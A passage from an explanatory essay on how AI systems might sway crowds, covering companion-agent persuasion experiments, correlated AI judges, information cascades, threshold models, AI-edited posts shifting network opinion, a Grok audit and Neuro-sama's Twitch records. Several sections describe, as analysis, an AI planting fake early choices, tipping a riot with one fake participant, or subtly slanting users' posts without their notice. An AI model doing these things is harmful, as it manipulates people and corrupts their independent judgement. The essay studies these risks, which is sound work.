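An AI can also provide social proof by joining a conversation as another listener. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan chatted with an AI that urged them to eat more regular or more balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation, and the first AI tried to persuade it too. Yuu always began sceptical, but in two versions it came round in the third of five turns, while in the other it held out to the end. Yuu first had a friendly five-turn chat with the participant about everyday habits in the version where it held out and in one of the two where it came round.

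People who saw the companion, Yuu, give in after a friendly chat changed their attitudes by 0.63 points more, on a 5-point scale, than people who saw it hold out. The paper's title is based on differences of this kind. Sasaki and Inaba also tested a version without Yuu. The reported differences imply that, compared with that version, a persuaded Yuu added about 0.27 points of attitude change after a friendly chat and subtracted about 0.16 points without one. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

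The holdout had a clearer effect. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, attitudes changed by 0.36 points less than when participants faced the persuader alone. This resembles Asch's finding about allies, because one other doubter can make it easier to keep doubting. It is also a negative social effect, since adding a visible listener made the same persuader less effective. Sasaki and Inaba tested only a holdout who had already had a friendly chat with participants, so the effect may depend on people getting to know the doubter.

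Participants also went back over the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn. Acceptance jumped at the third turn, when Yuu gave in. But in the first turns, while Yuu was still objecting, acceptance had been lower than among people with no companion, so part of the jump may have been a recovery. The ratings could also reflect hindsight. Before the conversation, Sasaki and Inaba had trained participants to spot when an agent accepts persuasion, which probably drew attention to Yuu's change of mind.

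### Are copies of one model independent witnesses?

Three people who saw an accident from different corners are better evidence than one person who tells the story three times. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a formula for how much better. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, which is 1 − p. If K independent advisers all agree, then

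chance that they are right = 1 ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p)^K)

If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. Three exact copies of one adviser always agree, so their agreement is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser.

Real advisers usually fall between these extremes. The last column below adds a one-in-ten chance that a shared fault makes all the advisers give the same wrong answer; otherwise they judge independently.

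| Advisers who all agree | Right if independent | Right if exact copies | Right if they may share a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 70% | 20% |

When ten advisers may share a fault, unanimous agreement among them is a bad sign. If they were independent and each wrong 30% of the time, all ten would be right less than 3% of the time, so a shared fault is the more likely explanation for their agreement.

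AI systems do share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied LLMs that judge which of two answers is better. They measured how strongly the judges' errors correlate, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

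Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Combining leading models from different companies did not solve the problem. Three from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two. Hossain and colleagues caution that this effective number of judges measures lost statistical information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. Judging answers is also a different task from arguing about policy. Still, every agent in Song's experiment read from the same script, so the correlation was 1 by design and the five agents were equivalent to one.

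Agents that read each other's messages may become even less independent. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Asch's experiment in which models were told that a fictitious group had unanimously chosen a different word from theirs. The models often switched when the group's word was close in meaning to their own, but almost never when the meanings were far apart.

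When one model gives the same answer on repeated attempts, the agreement is evidence that the answer was not an occasional slip. A model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so developers sometimes take a majority vote over many attempts to filter out such slips. A vote does not filter out a mistake that the model makes every time, or a conclusion that an operator has told every copy to reach.

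People who respond to copies may not notice that the copies are connected. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups often treated related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Separate names, faces and turns to speak make this mistake easier to make. Some of Lee and Lee's participants judged independence by behaviour. They dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and trusted the lone dissenter as more independent, although all three agents ran on GPT-4o. Others found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure, and held their original view more firmly.

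Other people may know that the voices are connected and still feel pressure to agree. Song's participants reported more pressure without finding the arguments any more convincing, and many of Asch's students went along with people they thought were just copying one another. If this explanation is right, telling users that five agents are the same model would correct their beliefs about the evidence but leave some of the discomfort of disagreeing.

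The students who gave in to the majority in Asch's experiment were more reasonable than they might seem. If everyone in a room misjudges lines 1% of the time, and six people who judged for themselves contradict you, you are almost certainly the one who is wrong. But Asch had told the six what to say, so their answers, like those of Song's majority, came from a single source.

Following a majority on a question of fact is reasonable when the follower has no better evidence and the majority's members are more likely to be right than wrong, formed their views independently and have no reason to misreport them. A majority can fail to meet these conditions even if nobody intends to deceive. In an information cascade, for example, each person sensibly ignores private information and follows those who chose earlier. The members of a majority can also be AI systems, and agreement among several that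 made different mistakes would be better evidence than agreement among a thousand people repeating one newspaper article.

Sometimes a majority is worth following even if none of its members has thought about the matter. A visitor to a city is right to stand on the same side of the escalator as everyone else, because the others' behaviour makes that side correct. Agreement among AI agents gives people no such reason to follow it, because people don't have to coordinate with those agents as they do with others on an escalator.

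## How a few early choices become a majority

The queue of forty people at the petition table began with one person, and each person who came later saw a slightly longer queue. Mathematical models of this process show how much can depend on the first few people. An AI that supplied those early choices, or altered what others saw of them, might not need to persuade most of the crowd. But these models only show what follows from their assumptions, so we need evidence from people to know whether real crowds behave this way.

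### Information cascades

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar one. Suppose people leave a station one at a time and choose between two cafés, each equally likely to be the better one. Each person has a private tip that is right two times in three, and nobody's tip depends on anybody else's. People can see which café everyone before them chose, but not the tips those people had. They care only about picking the better café, and they follow their own tip when the evidence is tied.

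The first customer has only her own tip, so she follows it. The second can work out her tip from her choice. If his own tip agrees, he goes to the same café, and if it disagrees, the two tips cancel out and he follows his own. Both choices therefore match the tips behind them, and the third customer can work out both tips. If the first two people chose the same café, she joins them even if her own tip favours the other one, because theirs still leads by two tips to one.

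Her decision is sensible, since a café that leads by one tip is the better one two times in three. But her choice reveals nothing about her tip, so the fourth customer knows no more than she did and makes the same choice, as does everyone after. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a complete blockage of learning. Even if the café has two hundred customers, their choices provide only as much evidence as two tips.

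How often does the crowd end up in the worse café? From a level start, the next two tips are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they conflict and cancel out, which puts the next customer in the same position as the first. A conflict only restarts the process, so

chance of a wrong cascade = 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

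Cascades also begin quickly. A crowd gets past its tenth member without a cascade only if five pairs of customers in a row conflict, which happens less than 2% of the time.

A crowd that is right 80% of the time does better than one person with a tip, who is right 67% of the time, but much worse than it could. If 100 people wrote down their tips before anyone moved and then all went to the café named in more of the tips, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

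The exact figures depend on what people do when the evidence is tied. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 1/5 to 2/7, because a choice made by coin toss can mislead those who choose later.

### Planted choices and public corrections

Now suppose that the owner of the worse café pays someone to go in first, and everyone else takes this for a real customer's choice. The next person has a wrong tip one time in three. In that case she follows the stooge, and a wrong cascade begins. Two times in three she has a right tip, which ties the evidence, so she goes to the better café. The score is then level, and the chance of a wrong cascade from there is the usual 1/5. Altogether,

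chance of a wrong cascade after one planted choice = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5) = 7/15

or about 47%. If two stooges go in first, the third person sees two apparent tips for the worse café and ignores her own. A wrong cascade is then certain, even though every real customer reasons correctly.

The timing of stooges matters more here than their number. A stooge who goes second raises the chance of a wrong cascade as much as one who goes first, but a stooge who goes third raises it only to about 32%. By then the first two real customers have started a correct cascade 4/9 of the time, and the calculation assumes that people in a cascade ignore a lone deviator. The tie rule also matters. If customers toss a coin when the evidence is tied, one stooge at the front raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 16/21, or 76%.

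These effects of a single fake choice are far larger than the effect of the planted up-votes on the news site. Readers there could judge each comment for themselves, whereas the café's customers have only a weak tip and one another's choices to guide them.

An honest AI could also make the crowd worse off by being slightly better informed than everyone else. Suppose an AI announces its choice first, and everybody knows that it is right 70% of the time. Each person's own tip is right only 67% of the time, so anyone whose tip disagrees with the AI will trust the AI instead. Everyone therefore follows the AI, their choices reveal nothing about their tips, and the crowd is right 70% of the time instead of 80%. Bikhchandani and colleagues derive the general version of this result for human leaders. They point out that a group might do better if its best-informed member decided last, though they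 find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself.

Cascades are easy to start and easy to break because they rest on so little information. Suppose hundreds of people are in the worse café when a newspaper publishes a review favouring the other one, and the review is exactly as reliable as a private tip. The cascade rests on two tips, so the review cuts the worse café's lead to one. A passer-by whose own tip favours the better café now faces a tie and goes there. People's choices reveal their tips again, and the crowd has an 8/15 chance of ending up in the better café. Two such reviews at once would raise this chance to 4/5, three would raise it to 14/15, and four would make the outcome certain.

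A different correction would reveal that the first two customers were stooges. Since everyone else was copying them, this should remove all the evidence for the worse café and put the two cafés back on equal terms. But it works only if people realise that the hundreds of later customers were copying. The research on copied advisers suggests that people may instead count each of those customers as a separate reason to choose the worse café.

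Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how public information corrects cascades over time when private signals are right 75% of the time. Without any public information, the thousandth person was in a correct cascade in 81% of cases. With an average of one public signal per thousand people, the figure was 86%, and with ten it was 98%. But they also show that a vague announcement before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first choices less revealing.

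These results are mathematical, and for evidence about people, Bikhchandani and colleagues rely mostly on historical cases. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, although the hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. A cascade would explain both the quick rise and the collapse, but so would the growers each trying the corn and disliking it.

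The theory also covers only informational influence, in which people copy others because they think those others know something. When people conform to avoid being punished or shunned, the pressure grows as more people join, and a new fact may not change anyone's behaviour. Public corrections therefore work well against cascades but poorly against social pressure.

### Thresholds

Some people know what they want to do, unlike the café's customers, but hold back because it is risky to be among the first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. A threshold belongs to one person, whereas critical mass is the share of committed members at which a minority can change a whole group's convention. Granovetter's main example was a riot. The police are less likely to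 catch any one rioter in a large riot, so someone with a lot to lose waits until many others have joined.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

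If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a disturbed individual. He warns that we can't use a crowd's behavior to work out what its members want.

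In general, at each step, everyone whose threshold is no higher than the number of people already acting joins in, and the process stops when no one new joins.

An AI could in principle tip either crowd. In the second, a single fake participant would bring the visible number of rioters to two, both people with a threshold of 2 would join, and the riot would spread to everybody. In the first, an AI could stop the riot by privately persuading one particular person to wait until one more person had joined. But the AI would have to know whom to approach, and thresholds are invisible until people act.

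Knowing the exact mix of riot thresholds in a city would not be enough to predict whether a crowd there would riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Suppose 1% of the population holds each threshold from 0 to 99, and 100 people gather at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of such crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no riot would start. Another 14% would contain exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person would riot alone. More than half of all crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the population's mix.

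Small differences can also matter when thresholds are distributed more realistically. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was below about 12.2, no more than about six people joined the riot. Just above that value, nearly everyone did.

Friendships also affect who joins. Suppose someone will join once half of a crowd of 100 has, and 48 have. This person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. The crowd then appears to be 63/120, or 52.5%, committed, so the person joins. But an unlucky pattern of friendships can break the chain as easily as a missing person can. When Granovetter's team simulated the original square on a computer with friendships added, the most common result in most versions was a single rioter.

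Granovetter did not test the model on people. Its assumption that everyone knows their threshold exactly and never acts early or late looks especially unrealistic. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) relaxed this assumption in a simulation. The simulated people were most likely to act when enough others had done so, but they sometimes joined too soon, held back or dropped out. These errors occurred 3% of the time, averaged over all possible situations, but were much more common near the threshold. Someone waiting for just one more person joined anyway 45% of the time.

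Macy and Evtushenko found that this randomness made crowds easier to predict, contrary to their expectations. They simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's tipping point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people were slightly erratic, every crowd reached full participation within about 25 steps, because someone always joined early when participation would otherwise have stalled. Crowds of 1,000 did so within ten steps, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

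If real people are this erratic, Granovetter's example exaggerates how much one person can matter in a large crowd. A large and fairly willing crowd would act sooner or later, with or without an AI leading it. A single planted participant, or one person an AI had persuaded, would make more difference in a small group.

### What visible popularity did to a music market

Both models suggest that the same people, facing the same options, could end up with very different majorities. Real songs and riots cannot confirm this, because each has only one history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested the idea by running the same market several times in parallel, in an experiment widely known as Music Lab.

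Salganik and colleagues recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The choices of people who saw no download counts served as a measure of each song's quality.

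Showing people the download counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller one, than when people chose without seeing the counts. A song's share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that had seen no counts. Both effects were stronger in the version of the experiment that listed the songs in a single column from most to least downloaded than in the version that arranged them randomly. Quality still mattered, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

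This is strong evidence about humans, because participants were assigned to worlds at random. It does not show that they reasoned like the café's customers. Salganik and colleagues describe the result as reminiscent of information cascades but not identical to them, and music is partly a matter of taste. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people chose to listen to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. On this account, the counts influenced what people paid attention to without changing their judgement of it. The planted votes on the news site, by contrast, seem to have changed how readers judged the comments.

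Visible popularity gives an AI something to manipulate, but it also makes the result harder to control. In the earlier Music Lab work, separate groups of similar listeners favoured different songs from the same list, so someone who wanted a particular song to win could not have relied on the crowd to choose it. Faking a song's popularity can help. In a later Music Lab experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became self-fulfilling, though the very best songs recovered.

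*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how, in theory, a crowd could overturn an inferior option's early lead. Many people follow the majority, but a substantial number resist it and choose the better option. Each of their choices makes the better option look slightly more popular, so the next person is more likely to choose it, until it takes the lead. This cannot happen in the café model, where nobody resists once a cascade has begun. If enough people do resist, an AI trying to keep an inferior option ahead might have to keep adding support for it.

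### Opinion averaging in a network

People choose one café or the other, but they can change an opinion by degrees. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, named after the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At every step, people mix the opinion they started with and the average opinion of those they listen to:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion of neighbours

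The number λ measures how stubborn a person is. Someone with a λ of 1 would never change their opinion, while someone with a λ of 0 would simply adopt the average of their neighbours' previous opinions. That average can give some neighbours more weight than others.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, added an AI that changes what people see of one another's opinions. It might polish a post before its author publishes it, or add an explanation that affects how readers understand it. In the simplest version,

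opinion that readers see = m × author's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m measures how faithfully it passes opinions on. If m were 1, readers would see exactly what the author thought. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour, whom everyone hears and who never changes its mind.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and has a stubbornness of 0.2, m is 0.9, and the AI's neutral point is 0.8. The AI moves a post from 0.5 to (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.53, a change of 0.03 that the author might not notice. Readers then move to (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.53) = 0.524. The AI also edits the posts these readers write, so the next posts people see are at 0.552. Opinion reaches 0.541 after the second round and 0.554 after the third.

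The process slows down and stops where another round would change nothing. If x is the opinion at that point,

x = (0.2 × 0.5) + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08)

x = 0.164 + 0.72x

x = 0.164 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.586

Opinion has moved by 0.086, nearly three times the initial change in any single post. No single edit caused most of this shift. The first round moved people by 0.024, and each later round added 72% as much as the one before, because people keep 80% of what they see and the AI passes on 90% of what they think.

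Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general formula for the shift in average opinion:

total shift = average first edit × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9. The table shows how heavily the result depends on stubbornness when the AI and the starting opinion stay the same.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Where opinion settles | Total shift as a multiple of the first edit |
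|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.697 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.586 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.507 | 0.2 |

With this AI, the network amplifies the bias only if stubbornness is below about 0.47. Above that, people hold their original views firmly enough that the final shift is smaller than the first edit. The direction of the shift depends on where people start. A population that began at 0.9 would move down towards 0.8, and one that began at 0.8 would stay there.

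The formula is a theorem that holds under three conditions. Everyone must be equally stubborn, the AI must edit every post in the same linear way, and everyone must have the same total influence on others. The last condition is met if, for example, friends always influence each other equally. Real networks break all three. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments with people that give the averaging model some support, but those experiments did not have an AI editing what people told each other.

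### How much AI changes what people write

Tsirtsis and colleagues then measured whether real LLMs change the opinions expressed in texts they edit. They gave nine models from five families short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and feminism. They asked the models to improve a post or turn an argument into one, while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 to 1 before and after editing. The main analysis left out any edited text that switched sides, on the assumption that the author would have refused to publish it.

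All the models introduced biases, mostly in similar directions. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic in the main dataset except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The bias applied to a whole topic, so it strengthened posts on one side and weakened those on the other.

A model's stated opinions only roughly predicted how it would edit posts. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed favourable opinions but edited posts in the opposite direction. An auditor who only asked the models for their opinions would have missed this.

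Tsirtsis and colleagues measured biases in texts and did not test how the texts affect readers. For that effect, they cite earlier experiments in which opinionated writing assistants shifted the views that users expressed without the users noticing. The classifiers may have made mistakes, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest repeating the work with human judges. However, when they gave a model an ideological viewpoint, the biases shifted in the expected direction, which makes it less likely that the scores were meaningless.

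To see what such edits might do to a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues combined Gemma's measured biases with a real map of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million connections. They invented the users' opinions and stubbornness. In one set of simulations, 40% of users initially leaned in favour of abortion, and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, average opinion stayed on the "against" side. The more users had the AI edit their posts, the further the average moved in favour.

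When 60% of users adopted the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single edit, the largest ratio across many combinations of settings. As in the theorem, the shift was greater when people were less stubborn. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. No one has measured a shift like this on a real platform, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study to find out whether it occurs.

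Some of the products are real, however. LinkedIn offered AI improvements to users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing the feature in 2026, and X has an "Explain this post" button that asks the AI model Grok for context. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's button by sending Grok the instructions that X had published for it, together with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They collected five answers per post, each containing three claims, and had another AI model classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

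When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it, 10% opposed it, and the rest were neutral. When a post was pro-life, most claims supported it and 4% opposed it. After statistical adjustment, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points. It was also 4 points more likely to oppose a pro-choice post than a pro-life one.

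Tsirtsis and colleagues removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. Only the guideline telling Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives made a clear difference to both biases. It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it neither bias was statistically distinguishable from zero. The guideline does not mention abortion, so readers could not easily have predicted its effect.

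The audit shows that a platform can, intentionally or not, change the slant of millions of explanations by editing one sentence, but it doesn't show that any reader changed their mind. The posts were also from 2016 and covered a single topic, and the researchers reproduced the feature through Grok's programming interface instead of observing it on X.

Grok's explanations leaned pro-life, while the models that edited posts leaned the other way. If a platform used both kinds of AI, their effects might partly cancel out. In an averaging model, they would be two invisible neighbours who disagree.

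### Like-minded and mixed groups

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) examines whether an AI's influence depends on who else is in the group. The study simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. LLMs played the human members, who rated each statement on a 5-point scale, exchanged brief reasons and remembered their last four exchanges. In most versions, the members also consulted an AI that agreed with them, disagreed with them or stayed neutral. Some groups had four similar members, while others had seven with more varied backgrounds.

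Compared with discussions without AI, a neutral AI changed the average rating by 0.123 points in the like-minded groups and by 0.069 in the mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push one another towards extreme positions, and that a neutral voice can interrupt this. In a mixed group, other members already supply the missing views. An AI that disagreed with people had nearly the same effect in both kinds of group (0.128 and 0.123 points), without knowing anything about them.

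We would expect something similar from the averaging model. An AI with a neutral point of 0.5 would not change the average of an evenly divided group. With the stubbornness and m from the worked example, it would lower the average of a group that began at 0.9 to about 0.79. The like-minded group moves further because it starts further from the AI's position.

But Grisold and Schneider measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so their figures are consistent with moderation but don't establish it. The figures also include random differences between runs. All the effects are small on a 5-point scale.

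The larger doubt is whether LLMs react to persuasion as people do. In the mixed groups, the effect of a disagreeing AI rose from 0.123 to 0.211 when it had a profile of the person it was addressing. Hackenburg and colleagues studied tens of thousands of British adults and found that giving an AI personal information about them made almost no difference to how far it moved their opinions. The two studies used different kinds of profile and different topics, which may explain part of the gap. An LLM playing a religious pensioner may also respond more readily to arguments aimed at religious pensioners than a real one would. Grisold and Schneider offer their results as hypotheses to test on people.

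## Live streams and shared goals

Listeners in Music Lab could see from download counts what others had chosen, but they had no shared goal. Live-streaming platforms often add one. A collective-goal mechanic is a platform feature that shows a group its progress towards a shared target, often with a deadline and public credit for contributors. On 1 January 2025, during about three hours of an event with this feature, viewers and a sponsor bought nearly 85,000 subscriptions to a channel whose star is an LLM.

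People give large sums to human streamers through the same feature, so we need to know how the feature affects giving before crediting the AI. If the AI did move the crowd to act, as it seems to have done, it did so on a scale that no experiment has approached.

### How a Hype Train works

On Twitch, a live-streaming platform, viewers can subscribe to a channel for $4.99 a month at the basic rate, or buy subscriptions for other viewers. They can also "cheer" with Bits, a virtual currency that earns the streamer one cent per Bit. Twitch (2020) launched the Hype Train to build on moments when many people do these things at once. A train starts when enough different people contribute, and the streamer sets the number required. That number resembles one of Granovetter's thresholds, except that it applies to the whole group. An on-screen bar called the Hype-o-Meter fills as people give, and each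 time it fills, the train reaches a new level. If the train succeeds, every contributor receives an emote, a small picture to use in chat.

Hype Trains had five levels at launch, according to Engadget's *Twitch Hype Train rewards hot donation streaks with free emotes* (2020), but the longest now pass level 100. Iyer explains in *Vedal's AI VTuber Neuro-sama shatters Twitch Hype Train record again* that viewers have five minutes to complete each level. When they succeed, the clock resets and the next level costs more. If they run out of time, the train ends.

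Many of the biggest Hype Trains happen during a subathon, a continuous stream in which each subscription adds time to a countdown and the stream ends when the countdown does. Michigan Public (2023) describes one by Kai Cenat, a human streamer who broadcast continuously for 30 days, including while he slept, and became the most-subscribed streamer on Twitch. When a Hype Train runs during a subathon, each subscription moves the train towards its next level and also extends the stream for everyone.

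### Progress, deadlines and the temptation to let others pay

Suppose a level costs $1,000, viewers have given $950, and 30 seconds remain. A viewer who gives $50 now completes the level and wins the group another five minutes. The same $50 at the start of the level would barely have moved the progress bar. People who want their money to make a difference should therefore be more willing to give near a goal.

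Kuppuswamy and Bayus (2017), in *Does My Contribution to Your Crowdfunding Project Matter?*, studied projects on Kickstarter, where people pledge money towards a target by a fixed date. Support increased as a project approached its target and fell after the project reached it. The study was observational, and creators may also campaign harder near the target, so closeness to the goal may not explain the whole increase.

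The viewer in the example might also keep her $50 because somebody else will probably pay. Suppose that 20 other people are watching, and that each has a 10% chance of giving $50 in the last 30 seconds, whatever the others do. Then

chance that nobody else completes the level = 0.9^20 ≈ 12%

With 100 other viewers, it falls to about 1 in 38,000. If she cares only about completing the level, she has almost no reason to pay in a large crowd. Since every viewer can reason the same way, a large audience could let a train end even though each of them wanted it to continue.

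*Crowdfunding Creative Ideas* (2018), by Kuppuswamy and Bayus, reports that people were less likely to back a Kickstarter project that had already attracted a lot of support, apparently because they assumed others would provide the rest. The effect weakened as the deadline approached. Support was heaviest in the first and last weeks of a campaign.

A Hype Train seems well designed to avoid this problem. A Kickstarter project has one target, and people lose interest once it is met. When viewers complete a level on a Hype Train, an unfunded one starts immediately, so they can't assume for long that others will fund it. They also come close to a goal repeatedly, whereas Kickstarter backers usually do so only once per campaign.

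The five-minute deadline probably matters less than it appears to. In December 2025, viewers of the AI's channel completed 123 levels in around two and a half hours, an average of 73 seconds each, so no more than about 30 levels could have taken the full five minutes. The early levels are cheap and the late ones cost the most, so if viewers ever came close to the deadline, it was presumably on the late levels.

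### Public credit and the size of the audience

Only contributors receive the emote, and the two who give most also receive a "Conductor" badge. According to StreamDatabase's *Current Hype Train Conductor*, they keep this badge until the next train produces new conductors. They then get a permanent badge marking them as former conductors. These rewards give people a reason to pay even if they are sure the train will continue without them.

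In a field experiment on a Chinese live-streaming platform, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2021) added synthetic viewers to real streams to make the audience look larger than it was. The study, published in *Marketing Science* as *Do Larger Audiences Generate Greater Revenues Under Pay What You Want?*, found that the average tip per viewer mostly rose with audience size. Lu and colleagues attribute this to people's concern for how they look to others. A larger audience could also have reduced tips, because the streamer has less time to respond to each tipper.

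This experiment is the best causal evidence here about live streams because the researchers controlled the audience size. It is also a warning that fake viewers can encourage people to tip. But viewers were tipping a streamer rather than filling a shared meter, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wish to look generous would still lead them to give if they could see that others were about to complete a level.

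Twitch has also rewarded viewers for setting records. Dot Esports reports that in March 2024 Twitch announced a Hype Train reward that would take a six-figure sum to obtain. Less than a week later, viewers of Jason Thor Hall, a game developer who streams as Pirate Software, earned it with a train that reached level 106, up from his previous record of 55. Everyone who took part received a special emote, and Hale (2024) adds that any streamer who later matches the record earns the emote for their viewers. The timing suggests that the reward helped, but Hall's viewers had organised the attempt as a community and might have made the attempt anyway.

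### Rivalry between groups

A record also gives one group of fans another group to beat. Tubefilter's *An AI VTuber is setting world records on Twitch* reports that when the AI's channel overtook Hall's in January 2025, Hall congratulated its developer and promised that his own community of "goblins" would "return fire" on April Fools' Day. According to Synnistry's *Why Neuro-sama Needs Guardrails Like Every Other AI*, the AI's fans, who call themselves the Swarm, had recently lost an award for the most dedicated fanbase to another streamer's followers. They made a running joke of being the "least dedicated fanbase" and took the defeat as a reason to prove otherwise.

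Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rivalry binds a group together. Deutsch and Gerard's students copied far more errors when they thought their group was competing for a prize. But copying an answer costs no money, and we can't tell from Hall's promise or the Swarm's joke how much money rivalry raised. Rivalry also can't be essential to setting a record, because after January 2025 the channel was beating its own records.

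### Neuro-sama's records

The AI is Neuro-sama, a VTuber (a streamer who appears as an animated character) created by a British programmer known as Vedal. Most VTubers have a human performer, but an LLM writes Neuro-sama's words and software speaks them. It began as a program that played a rhythm game, and first talked to viewers on 19 December 2022. A few weeks later Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks for hateful conduct, which most observers linked to remarks such as one denying the Holocaust. Neuro-sama now plays games, sings, answers viewers and argues with Vedal, often alongside a second AI character, its "twin sister" Evil Neuro. A subathon begins each year on the anniversary of the 2022 debut.

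Its three records appear below with the human one that they replaced. The last column estimates the streamer's income using Tubefilter's assumptions, which are that every subscription cost $4.99 and that Twitch kept half:

income = (subscriptions × $4.99 ÷ 2) + (Bits × $0.01)

| Train | Level | Subscriptions | Bits | Estimated income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate Software, 1 April 2024 | 106 | 54,380 | 8,225,386 | $218,000 |
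| Neuro-sama, 1 January 2025 | 111 | 84,904 | 1,201,225 | $224,000 |
| Neuro-sama, 23 December 2025 | 123 | 118,989 | 1,000,073 | $307,000 |
| Neuro-sama, 5 January 2026 | 126 | 126,273 | 1,194,921 | $327,000 |

Iyer and Tubefilter's *It's happening* put the December train at level 123, while Soap Central's *How does Twitch's Hype Train work?* puts it at 120. The lower number is probably a mistake or an early figure, because Soap Central's counts of subscriptions and Bits are identical to Iyer's. *Vedal987 smashes Twitch Hype Train record for third time* (Pring, 2026) also reports level 126 for the January 2026 train.

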